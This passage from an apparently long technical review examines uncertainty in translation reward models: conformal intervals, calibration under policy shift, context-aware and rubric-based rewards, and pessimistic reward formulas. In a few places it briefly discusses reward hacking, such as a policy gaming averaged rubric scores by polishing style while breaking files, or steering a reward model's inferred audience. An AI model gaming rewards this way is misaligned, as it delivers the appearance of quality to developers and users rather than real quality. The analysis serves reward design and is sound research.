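| Quantile regression (symmetric) | 78.7% | 69.0% | 90.5% | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 82.2% | 68.3% | 89.9% | 1.31 | 2.30 |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | 86.2% | 66.1% | 89.9% | 1.14 | 2.49 |

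The intervals from dropout and the ensemble had to be widened to seven or eight times their original width to reach the target. Rescaling lowered coverage for the three methods that had started out best, because the average error over many confidence levels can be small even when the error at 90% is large. Conformal prediction reached the target for every method, but its intervals are wide. If human scores followed a bell curve, the middle 90% of them would span 3.3 standard deviations, and the ensemble's intervals would be only slightly narrower than that range, which ignores the translation.

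Coverage also varied by language pair, which the overall figures don't show. With conformal dropout intervals, coverage was 98% for English to Chinese but 81% for Tamil to English. It was above 90% for all seven pairs out of English and below 90% for all nine into English. Coverage varied least with heteroscedastic regression, from 86% to 94%. Zerva and Martins then calculated a separate $\hat q$ for each language pair, which brought coverage to between 87.7% and 91.7% for every pair and method. This correction requires held-out ratings for every pair.

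Differences in coverage between quality levels were harder to correct. For translations that people scored at least 1.5 standard deviations below average, the dropout intervals contained fewer than half of the human scores. Zerva and Martins grouped the held-out translations by human score, with at least 200 in each group, and calculated $\hat q$ for each group. A new translation has no human score, so they assigned it to a group by its predicted score. Coverage of the worst translations improved but stayed far below 90%, probably because a bad translation with a high predicted score ends up in the wrong group. Grouping by predicted uncertainty, which the model also calculates for new translations, brought coverage close to the target in every group.

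Even a perfect model's intervals would cover the worst translations less often than the rest. If quality were completely unpredictable, the correct 90% interval would be the same for every translation, and it could leave out the worst 5% every time. Coverage among translations with high predicted scores is a better check for a reward model, because training reinforces those translations.

*Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) produces a distribution of possible scores for each translation instead of one interval. The method keeps the sign of each held-out error, rescales it for the difficulty of the new translation and adds it to the predicted score. With a prediction of 78, rescaled errors of −10, −2 and +5 give possible scores of 68, 76 and 83. With 99 errors instead of three, a developer can estimate the probability that a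 translation scores below 70 by counting the possible scores below 70.

The data came from WMT's 2020 quality-estimation task and consisted mostly of Wikipedia sentences, each scored by three annotators. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, averaged over 50 confidence levels, for the conformal method and a bell curve of fixed width. Giovannotti first shuffled the data so that the held-out and test sentences would resemble each other, then repeated the test with the task's original split.

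| Language pair | Fixed width, shuffled | Conformal, shuffled | Fixed width, original split | Conformal, original split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 13.88 | 2.06 | 6.56 | 3.75 |
| English to Chinese | 3.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| Romanian to English | 3.96 | 1.88 | 7.48 | 4.04 |
| Estonian to English | 4.20 | 1.69 | 1.65 | 2.78 |
| Sinhala to English | 2.82 | 1.34 | 3.20 | 4.03 |
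| Nepali to English | 3.11 | 1.62 | 5.23 | 3.29 |

On shuffled data, the conformal method was better calibrated than the fixed-width curve for all six language pairs. On the original split, it was worse for three of them, although the sentences came from the same competition. Better calibration also didn't help find bad translations, since both methods identified the worst tenth about equally well for every pair. The conformal intervals were narrower, but for Estonian the 90% interval still averaged about 55 points on the 100-point scale. An interval that wide around a score of 60 covers everything from a translation with major mistakes to one that closely preserves the meaning.

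### Confidence in preference models

When people have only compared texts, nobody has observed the reward, so developers can't check its interval directly. *RewardUQ* checks the probability of a preference instead. Suppose a model gives one answer a reward of 1.0 ± 0.3 and another 0.2 ± 0.3. The difference is 0.8 but could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer has a 69% chance of being preferred, with bounds of 55% and 80%.

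The paper compares four kinds of reward model for assistants' answers: an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of adapters that adjust the language model, Monte Carlo dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. It measures the calibration error of the predicted probabilities and how far observed frequencies fall outside the models' bounds. Very wide bounds would score perfectly on the second measure, so the paper also counts confident predictions, those where the intervals for the two answers don't overlap.

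If $W$ is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, $C_T$ the share it ranks correctly with confidence and $C_F$ the share it ranks wrongly with confidence, the paper's overall score is

$$\text{RS}=\frac{C_T}{W+0.2(1-W)}-\frac{C_F}{(1-W)+0.2W}$$

A model that ranks 80 of every 100 pairs correctly scores 0.58 if it is confident in 60 of its correct rankings and 5 of its 20 mistakes. It would score 0.40 if it were confident in every ranking, and 0 if it were never confident. The weight of 0.2 is a choice about how much accuracy should count relative to confidence, and another value could change the ranking of models.

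None of the four methods was best in every setting. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose model, the adapter ensemble and dropout did better than these methods because they adjust the language model during training. The Bayesian last layer had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training sets. Gains shrank as the language model grew, which the paper attributes to larger models being overconfident.

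The methods had similar calibration errors, mostly below 0.10, partly because the researchers preferred settings that met a calibration threshold on validation data. They deliberately didn't test the models in reinforcement learning, so the results don't show which method best protects a policy from reward hacking.

### When training changes the translations

The main objection to relying on conformal intervals in training is that the translations stop resembling the held-out ones. Choosing translations by their scores causes this even if the policy never changes. In the earlier example of 100 equally good translations, where the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 5, a 90% interval extends 8.2 points on either side of each score. The interval around the top-scoring translation contains the true quality only if none of the 100 is overrated by more than 8.2 points. If the errors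 are independent, the probability of this is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, even though the 100 intervals still have 90% coverage on average. With eight translations, the probability is 66%.

The policy also changes during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model is the best fit to human judgement only on the kind of text it learned from. If the model can't represent human judgement exactly, the fit worsens as the policy's output moves away from that text, even with unlimited data from the original policy. MetricX's high scores for Korean output are an extreme case, because errors on held-out, ordinary Chinese translations can't be used to estimate how wrong those scores are. Pan and colleagues calibrate their intervals once, before policy training, and acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals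 unreliable.

Calibration can hold up during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a judge's stated probabilities on 25,600 answers from a policy in training. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the judge did not overrate the answers on average. But the policy was small, the run was short, and every question had a known answer.

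One approach is to reweight the held-out errors. If vague paraphrases make up 10% of the held-out translations but 40% of what the policy now writes, each held-out paraphrase counts four times as much in the calculation of the interval's width. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) re-estimates such weights at every update by training a classifier to distinguish old answers from new ones, which needs no new human labels. In a toy task where a small language model learned to pick one of ten words, the intervals had 93% coverage against a 90% target.

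That result is weak evidence for translation. Every method in the comparison used the same weights, so the experiment doesn't show what coverage would have been without them. The policy also had only ten possible answers, whereas a translation system can write something that no held-out example resembles. Reweighting can't supply errors for Korean output if the held-out set contains none. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also notes that such weights are hard to calculate for complex data, which has limited the use of these methods in practice.

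Adaptive methods instead widen the next interval after each miss and narrow it slightly after each hit. With a 90% target, the adjustment for a miss is nine times as large, so the two balance when one score in ten falls outside its interval. In *Green SARC* (2026), which predicts the cost of running AI agents, a threshold calibrated on short conversations was unnecessarily cautious on long ones, giving 98.8% coverage. Adaptive updating lowered coverage to 90.0%. However, the method requires the true value soon after each prediction, and human translation scores are not available as quickly as agent costs, which are known almost immediately.

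The most dependable way to keep confidence calibrated is to recalibrate on the policy's current output. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics, science and programming problems, using conformal thresholds to determine how many answers to sample. A model calibrated on school mathematics had 87.9% coverage on similar problems, close to its 88% target, but only 70.4% on graduate-level science questions. During training, the researchers recalculated the thresholds every 50 steps using 200 held-out problems, and coverage at these checkpoints was never more than 0.2 percentage points below target.

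Programs checked those answers cheaply, but translations need human raters. Collecting 200 ratings at each of six checkpoints would take about 11 hours at the pace of WMT's ordinary evaluation, or 126 hours at the pace of the experts in Popov and colleagues' study. That is affordable for one language pair but expensive for 70. Training would also have to pause while the raters worked or continue with outdated intervals. Raters should score the translations that the reward model ranks highest, rather than a random sample of the policy's output, to account for the effect of selection.

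### Calibrated to the wrong question

Even with fresh ratings, coverage is measured against human scores, which contain noise. If one rater's scores have a standard deviation of 10 around a translation's true quality, a reward model that predicted the true quality exactly would still need an interval of ±16 points to cover 90% of them. A wide interval can therefore reflect noise in the ratings rather than the model's uncertainty about quality. Good coverage also doesn't prove that the model's scores are accurate. WMT's quick ratings missed most of the errors that Popov and colleagues' experts found, and intervals calibrated on such ratings would contain 90% of quick scores however far those scores were from the experts' judgement.

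The purpose of the translation is usually missing too. The guidelines behind Giovannotti's data assign scores of 70 to 90 to translations that closely preserve the meaning and 91 to 100 to perfect ones, but they don't specify a reader or a use. In the earlier example, the *vous* version of "I am glad that you agree" averaged 50 for a friend and 90 for a business partner. If all the raters had imagined a friend, a calibrated 90% interval would run from 34 to 66, and only about 1% of the scores for a business partner would fall inside it.

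More ratings from people who imagine a friend as the audience would only confirm that the interval is calibrated. Zerva and Martins' correction for language pairs could be adapted to audiences, with a separate $\hat q$ for each one. This would require held-out ratings labelled with the audience the raters had in mind. The reward model would also need the audience as input, because a different $\hat q$ changes the width of an interval but leaves its centre at 50.

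## Scoring a translation for a stated purpose

Raters would give the *tu* version of "I am glad that you agree" 90 in a message to a friend and 40 in one to a business partner, but a reward model that receives only the source and the translation has to give it a single score. Adding the purpose as a third input changes the reward from $r(x,y)$ to $r(x,y,c)$, where the context $c$ states the audience, tone or use. The model can then output 90 for the friend and 40 for the business partner. This works only if someone supplies the context or the model infers it, and the model then uses it.

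### Inferring the context, then judging

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, analysed these two steps separately for reward models that score AI assistants' answers. In translation terms, suppose a source $x$ could come with several contexts, and context $c$ has probability $p(c\mid x)$. Let $\Delta_c$ be the lead of one translation over another in context $c$, and $\Delta$ the average lead, weighted by those probabilities. With hats for the model's estimates, the error in the average lead has an upper limit:

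$$\bigl|\Delta-\hat\Delta\bigr|\le\underbrace{\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\bigl|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\bigr|}_{\text{judging}}+\underbrace{\sum_c\bigl|\hat\Delta_c\bigr|\,\bigl|p(c\mid x)-\hat p(c\mid x)\bigr|}_{\text{inferring}}$$

*Tu* scores 40 points higher than *vous* when the reader is a friend and 50 points lower when the reader is a business partner. If 90% of such messages go to friends, *tu* leads by 31 points on average. A reward model that scores both words perfectly for either reader but treats the readers as equally likely calculates an average lead of −5 and ranks *vous* higher. Its judging error is zero, but its probability for each reader is off by 0.4, so its inference error is $40\times0.4+50\times0.4=36$, which accounts for the whole difference. Better information about who receives the messages would correct this error, but more ratings with stated readers wouldn't.

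A more detailed context makes translations easier to judge but is itself harder to infer. In the extreme case, the context "the *tu* version is better" leaves nothing to judge, but inferring it is as hard as deciding which version is better in the first place. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that this trade-off is smooth. They also suggest that annotators might use their time better by describing contexts than by ranking ambiguous pairs.

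### Whether reward models use the context

To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which only the context determines the better answer. For example, a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza comes with two answers. One suits a context that calls for verified nutritional and historical facts, and the other suits a context that calls for the economic impact on the food industry. A model that ignores the context is therefore right half the time. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the more than 20,000 examples, giving each context as either a criterion or a scenario about the user. In a small check, people agreed with the intended preference 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

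Two further tests used pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. In the first, the prompt said that answers should be nonsense and their ratings random, so a model that followed it would agree with people's choices about 50% of the time. In the second, the prompt asked the model to rate poor answers higher, so agreement should fall well below 50%.

| Model | Correct, criterion given | Correct, scenario given | Agreement, nonsense prompt | Agreement, reversed prompt |
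|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| The same model after training on contexts | 98.5% | 96.2% | 53.5% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 49.8% | 39.3% |

The ordinary reward model used helpful contexts but largely ignored the two that contradicted its usual preferences. Training on contexts weakened those preferences without reversing them. The trained model's scores of 98.5% and 96.2% overstate its ability, because GPT-4 Turbo generated its training and test data in the same way. On a separate dataset with a different style of context, the trained model was right 78.7% of the time, up from 67.9% before training.

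Inferring the context was harder. GPT-4 inferred from each pair of chatbot answers what the user might have wanted. Adding this description raised the trained model's agreement with people only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Agreement rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 was also given the answer the person had chosen, but a description produced this way can reveal that choice.

A user's past choices are a fairer source of information about what they want. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would, and then inferred the profiles from those choices. Agreement with the simulated users' choices was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. A translation client's earlier choices between *tu* and *vous* might reveal a house style in the same way, though real clients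 are probably less consistent than simulated ones.

Later reward models accept a rubric, a written set of criteria, as part of the input. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The models read a task, one or more answers and any rubric, then produce their reasoning, a short explanation and a score. The 14-billion-parameter version performed about as well as an open model roughly nine times its size. The training data covered chat, general knowledge, coding, mathematics and safety, so the result doesn't show how well these models judge the tone of a translation.

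### Translation instructions in 50 languages

Merx and colleagues tested translation for stated purposes, using two separate scores. The first, a translation rating that follows ESA, measures how well a translation preserves the meaning. The second, adaptedness, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the translation suits the purpose in the instruction.

Native speakers of five languages scored 160 translations per language for meaning and for adaptedness. The two scores correlated at 0.86, but they differed by more than 20 points for 12% of all translations and for 21.4% of those from conversations. One Khmer translation received 100 for meaning and 50 for adaptedness, with the comment "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

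The main experiment used 504 English sentences and the same five target languages: French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. Gemini 3 Flash drafted an instruction for each sentence from notes about its domain, register and situation, and a person revised the draft. The table shows average scores for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

| What the model received with the sentence | Adaptedness | Translation rating |
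|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 74.2 | 80.5 |
| Five translated examples similar to the sentence | 77.1 | 81.3 |
| The surrounding paragraph | 71.8 | 77.9 |
| An instruction | 85.4 | 82.9 |

The paragraph often contains the clues behind the instruction, but providing it lowered both scores. Newer and larger models made better use of it. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the paragraph raised adaptedness by 0.9 points, while an instruction raised it by 10.2.

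Merx and colleagues repeated the comparison in more than 50 languages with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Instructions raised adaptedness by 16.9 points on average and the translation rating by 5.7, and all but one language benefited. Arabic and Japanese, whose grammar marks social relationships in detail, gained 20 to 28 points of adaptedness, compared with 13 to 16 for French, Italian and Dutch. In French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, social media posts gained 20 to 26 points, while news hardly changed, probably because a model's default style already suits it.

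Instructions can also make translations worse. The smallest Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, wrote in the wrong language or failed to translate in 7.0% of Javanese cases without instructions and 45.5% with them. Training it on translations from the 27-billion-parameter model reduced the rate with instructions to 4.0%.

In a test of formal and informal translation into eight languages, describing the situation gave 93.1% accuracy, almost as high as the 95.0% from explicitly naming the register (chance is 50%). The 93.1% comes from a revised test, because one scenario meant different things in different languages. For a public forum where two strangers talk, the model chose formal wording in 89.8% of Hindi translations but only 7.4% of German ones. A reward model therefore needs to account for each language's conventions as well as the context.

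### A judge that always sees the instruction

The table gives the correlations between automatic scores and the native speakers' scores. The XCOMET version in the comparison does not receive the instruction.

| Language | Judge, meaning | XCOMET, meaning | Judge, adaptedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.867 | 0.562 | 0.820 |
| Indonesian | 0.867 | 0.270 | 0.748 |
| Ukrainian | 0.803 | 0.613 | 0.570 |
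| Khmer | 0.731 | 0.513 | 0.535 |
| Javanese | 0.736 | 0.621 | 0.658 |

The judge agreed with people much better than XCOMET did, but in every language it agreed less well on adaptedness than on meaning. Each language had only one annotator, so the data can't show how closely two native speakers would have agreed. Giving the 27-billion-parameter model instructions raised the judge's scores but lowered XCOMET's by 0.014 to 0.049 in all five languages, so a policy trained on XCOMET would lose reward for following the client's instructions.

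The judge sees the instruction even when the translation model did not. It needs the instruction to score adaptedness, but it could score meaning from the source alone. When Merx and colleagues hid the instruction from the judge, the gain in the translation rating became a loss, going from +2.4 to −2.3 for French and from +1.2 to −3.4 for Khmer. One explanation is that a judge without the instruction mistakes deliberate changes for errors, as it might with the added *finalement* in the sarcastic message. Another is that a judge with the instruction overlooks changes in meaning because the tone fits. The human scores don't show which explanation is correct, because the annotators saw the instruction too.

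The gain in adaptedness is better supported. It was 12.7 points for French and 7.2 for Khmer when the judge saw the instruction but not the source, similar to the 9.3 and 7.9 when it saw both. The translation model, the judge and the drafter of the instructions all came from Google, so they might share preferences, but instructions helped Qwen 3.5, a model developed in China, by 9.7 points. A gender test that needed no judge also supports the result. The only clue to a person's gender was in the preceding sentence, and the model chose the right form in 47.0% of cases when given the sentence alone, 67.5% with the context and 72.9% with an instruction.

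### Rewards built from written criteria

A rubric divides the judgement of a translation into several separate scores. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes a reward in which a language model scores each translation on five dimensions: accuracy, fluency, consistency of terms and style, cultural appropriateness, and readability. Each dimension has its own scoring standards and a weight, and the training algorithm, GRPO, receives the combined score. The team doesn't give the weights in its description of the reward.

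If the combined score is a weighted average, it depends heavily on the weights. For example, a translation that reverses the meaning of one sentence might score 60 for accuracy and 100 on each of the other four dimensions. Its combined score is 92 with equal weights, but 76 if accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and the other dimensions 0.1 each. In a human evaluation on a scale from 0 to 4, the smaller HY-MT1.5 model averaged 2.74, compared with 2.69 for the best of five commercial systems. That result reflects the whole training process, so the rubric's contribution is unknown.

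Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *IFMTBench*, a benchmark from the same company, combine criteria differently. They separate requirements that a translation either meets or fails from qualities that vary by degree. Programs check the first kind, which includes glossary terms, file structure and untranslated computer code. A language model grades the second kind, style and use of context, from 0 to 5, and the grades are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If $s_g$ is 1 for a requirement met and 0 for one failed, and $s_k$ is one of the $n$ grades, then

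$$\text{score}=\prod_g s_g\times\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}s_k$$

Suppose a translated software file uses the right glossary terms and has perfect style and context, but the program can't read it because a bracket is missing. A plain average of the four scores is 0.75, while this formula gives 0. Sun and colleagues argue that a policy could exploit the average by improving style while breaking files.

The formula has drawbacks as a training reward. GRPO relies on score differences within a group of translations, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every file is broken, even if some of the translations are much better than others. The score also leaves out accuracy, which the benchmark measures separately with XCOMET. A policy rewarded only for following instructions could match the requested style and still mistranslate the sentence.

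The benchmark shows how much a general metric can miss. On single-requirement tasks, the weakest of the 15 models had an XCOMET score of 70.2 and an instruction score of 40.9, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.3 and 92.0. Sun and colleagues used the formula only for evaluation and left training with it to future work. *Hy-MT2* (2026) describes newer Tencent translation models that follow written instructions in several languages, and *Hy-MT3* reports far fewer failures to follow them.

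Breaking quality into parts doesn't guarantee that any part captures the purpose. *HOMURA* (2026) describes a reward for translations that must fit a time limit. One part translates the output back into the source language and measures how similar the result is to the original. The other gives 1 or 0 for grammar, readability and keeping to one language. The *tu* and *vous* versions would both translate back as "you" and are both grammatical, so neither part would distinguish them.

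### Criteria as draws from a distribution

If the client hasn't stated the criteria, the rubric is itself uncertain. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a rubric as a random draw from the criteria that might apply. General principles, such as accuracy, define a distribution $P(R)$ before anyone sees the text. The source, the language and the relationship between the speakers narrow this to $P(R\mid x)$. The reward is then an average over plausible rubrics:

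$$r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P(R\mid x)}\bigl[r_R(x,y)\bigr]$$

Many current methods use only one rubric for each input. Shan and Shao interpret reward hacking as overfitting to that rubric, since a policy can learn to satisfy its wording without meeting its intended purpose. They suggest that averaging over several rubrics would make this harder, but call this an untested hypothesis.

It is safer to average over wordings within each purpose and keep the purposes separate for as long as possible. Ten rewordings of "use a friendly tone" share an intention, so averaging over them reduces the influence of any one phrase. But averaging over a rubric for friends and a rubric for business partners, which have conflicting intentions, again gives the 65 that suits neither reader.

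### When nobody states a purpose

The system still has to produce something when the purpose is missing. Let $p$ be the probability that "I am glad that you agree" is for a friend. Using the earlier scores, the expected scores of the two versions are

$$\mathbb{E}[\textit{tu}]=90p+40(1-p)=40+50p,\qquad\mathbb{E}[\textit{vous}]=50p+90(1-p)=90-40p$$

*Tu* has the higher expected score only if $90p>50$, where $p$ is the probability that the addressee is a friend, so $p$ must exceed 5/9, or about 56%. The threshold is above one half because the wrong choice loses 50 points if the addressee is a business partner and 40 if the addressee is a friend.

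Averaging over contexts means choosing the version with the higher expected score. Guessing means choosing for the most likely reader alone, so the system switches to *tu* once $p$ passes one half. A Bradley–Terry model of raters' choices would switch at the same point. The table compares these methods with asking the user and offering both versions.

| Method | Score if a friend is 52% likely | Score if a friend is 90% likely | Added cost |
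|---|---|---|---|
| Average over readers | 69.2 (*vous*) | 85 (*tu*) | none |
| Guess the likelier reader | 66 (*tu*) | 85 (*tu*) | none |
| Ask the user | 90 | 90 | answering a question |
| Offer both versions | 90 | 90 | choosing between them |

Averaging is never worse than guessing by this measure, but it assumes a point matters equally to both readers. If offending a business partner matters twice as much as sounding cold to a friend, the threshold for *tu* rises from 56% to 71%. Averaging also needs a good estimate of $p$, and it still gives one reader the wrong version.

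A model is better at guessing the instruction when the surrounding text contains good clues. Merx and colleagues had a model read the paragraph, write its own instruction and then translate the sentence. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this achieved 71% of the gain in adaptedness that a curated instruction gave, and with Gemma 4 it achieved 80%. In the gender test, the self-written instruction gave 60.7% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for the context itself. A short instruction can capture the tone of a conversation but leave out the fact needed to choose the right pronoun.

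A reward model that infers the purpose should use only the source and the client's information, not the translation. Otherwise, a policy could always write *vous* and lead the reward model to infer that the reader should be addressed formally.

Asking the user is most valuable near the threshold, where it raises the expected score by about 22 points. If answering a question bothers the user as much as losing 5 points of quality, asking is worthwhile when the chance that the translation is for a friend is between 12.5% and 90%. Asking helps less when clients don't know what they want.

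Offering several versions avoids the question, but a user who can't read French needs labels such as "to a friend" and "to a business partner". The number of versions also grows quickly, since three independent two-way choices produce eight. A policy that offers alternatives needs a reward for the whole set, such as the score of the best version for each reader, averaged over readers. The pair of *tu* and *vous* then scores 90 whatever $p$ is, while two similar *vous* versions score little more than one of them would alone.

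### Whether fixed weights only hide the vagueness

A critic could say that a rubric replaces one vague judgement with five, and that the weights make the total look more exact than it is. The weights for investor texts ranked the same two translations in the opposite order from the weights for a revenue forecast, so the ranking is arbitrary if nobody has justified the weights.

If one translation is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one, it will score higher under any positive weights. Developers can find out how often the weights matter by rescoring the translations with a range of plausible weights and counting the pairs whose order changes. These pairs are cases of specification uncertainty, which asking the client could resolve.

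Learning the weights from data solves a different problem. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that two answers can earn the same total by meeting different criteria. They treat criteria like exam questions, which differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. If a text has quality $z$, the probability that it meets criterion $j$ is

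$$P_j(z)=\Phi\bigl(a_j(z-b_j)\bigr)$$

where $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply it separates good texts from bad ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains which criteria the text met, allowing for a prior assumption about typical quality. Yazdani and colleagues prove that when criteria differ in these two parameters, no fixed set of points extracts the most information at every level of quality.

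On medical and science questions and a general set of rubrics, this reward raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over fixed points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and none of the tasks was translation. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, so a better text is more likely to meet each of them. Accuracy and grammar may fit that assumption, but formality doesn't, because a more formal translation is better for one reader and worse for another. One can estimate from the data how well a criterion indicates quality, but not how much it should matter to a client.

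Weighting the criteria also doesn't remove vagueness within a criterion. In Sun and colleagues' rubric, a translation gets 4 out of 5 for style if one or two word choices "feel slightly generic", and 3 if it relies heavily on flavourless standard wording. Two careful raters could disagree about which score applies, however heavily style is weighted. Shan and Shao cite research in which rubric scores agreed only moderately with human judgments, even though the rubric described each level.

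A rubric score is less exact than it looks, as the critic says. But a single overall score contains the same trade-off between accuracy and style, and nobody can inspect or change it. If the weights are published, a client can at least object that style counts for too little. Shan and Shao warn that the way criteria are combined can conceal whose values dominate, which is a good reason to report the separate scores along with the total.

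## Training and choosing translations under an uncertain reward

A reward model may output a distribution of scores, but training algorithms such as GRPO need one number for each translation. Using the mean is simple, but it ignores the spread. Pessimism means using a lower number where the reward model is uncertain, so that the policy gains less from translations whose scores might be wrong. Developers can also use the distribution to choose among finished translations, decide which ones need a second opinion, and select what to have rated next.

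### Deriving a pessimistic reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), calculate how far to lower the reward by imagining an opponent. Let $p$ be the reward model's distribution for the reward $r$ of one translation. The opponent replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

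$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Bigr\}$$

To solve this, define a distribution that moves probability from high rewards to low ones:

$$Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr]$$

Substituting it into the opponent's total gives, for any $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log Z$$

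Since a KL divergence is never below zero, the opponent does best with $Q=Q^*$, which leaves

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr]$$

This number replaces the ordinary reward in training. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ here as in the penalty for moving away from the earlier model, which avoids an extra setting. They acknowledge that the two values could differ, because one limits how far the policy moves and the other sets how cautious the reward is.

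If $p$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula simplifies to

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.25 and the reward model scores two translations on a scale from 0 to 1. A literal one has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a freer one has a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The adjusted scores are $0.80-0.0025/0.5=0.795$ and $0.84-0.04/0.5=0.76$, so the literal translation ranks first despite its lower mean. If $\beta$ is above about 0.47, the freer translation ranks first.

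### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Earlier researchers had chosen their rules for uncertain rewards by intuition. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules follow from their formula. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for changing $p$ stops the opponent from changing it, and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears, and the formula gives the lowest score. When the scores are normally distributed, it gives the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

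The variance penalty can give badly wrong results when scores don't follow a bell curve, for example when eight of ten reward models give a translation 0.9 and the other two give it 0.2.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.20 | falls without limit |

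At 0.05, the variance penalty produces a reward far below the lowest of the ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula. But the variance is also hard to estimate. With five models and normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical error is 71% of the true variance.

The prescribed penalty is also much larger than one that worked in practice. Coste and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in one training experiment. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that they used elsewhere in the study, the formula would set $\lambda$ to 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances. Their paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that the prescribed value would work.

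### Why a Bayesian reading raises the reward

A Bayesian argument leads to the same formula with the signs reversed. It treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a translation with reward $r$ is a success, after shifting the rewards so that the highest is zero. If $r$ is uncertain, the overall probability of success is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over $p$. Converting this back into a reward gives

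$$\tilde r=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\bigr]$$

or $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for a bell curve. The exponential rises more steeply at high rewards, so the chance that a translation is excellent adds more than the chance that it is poor takes away. The literal translation now gets 0.805 and the freer one 0.92.

If the earlier model assigns the two translations equal probability and training reaches the exact maximum, the freer one gets 54% of their combined probability under the mean reward, 47% under the pessimistic reward and 61% under the Bayesian reward.

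Probability theory alone doesn't settle whether to use the mean reward, a pessimistic estimate or an optimistic one. The training objective is linear in the reward, so a developer who wanted to maximise its expected value would use the mean. The case for pessimism is that training favours the highest scores, which tend to be overestimates. Optimism makes more sense when the aim is to explore, because having people rate a translation whose reward is uncertain can improve the reward model.

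### Ignorance and taste

The lower score for the freer translation is justified if its spread comes from the reward model having seen too few ratings of similar translations, because 0.84 could then easily be an overestimate. The penalty would shrink as the model was trained on more of these ratings.

The variance penalty is questionable if the spread comes from differences in readers' tastes. Suppose the reward model has learned from plenty of data that four readers in five would give the freer version 0.94 and the fifth would give it 0.44. The mean is still 0.84 and the standard deviation 0.20, but now the mean is well established. The variance penalty again lowers the score to 0.76, and the exact formula lowers it to 0.73. The policy would learn to prefer the literal version, which most readers like less. Over many sentences, it would learn to write bland translations that no reader strongly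 dislikes.

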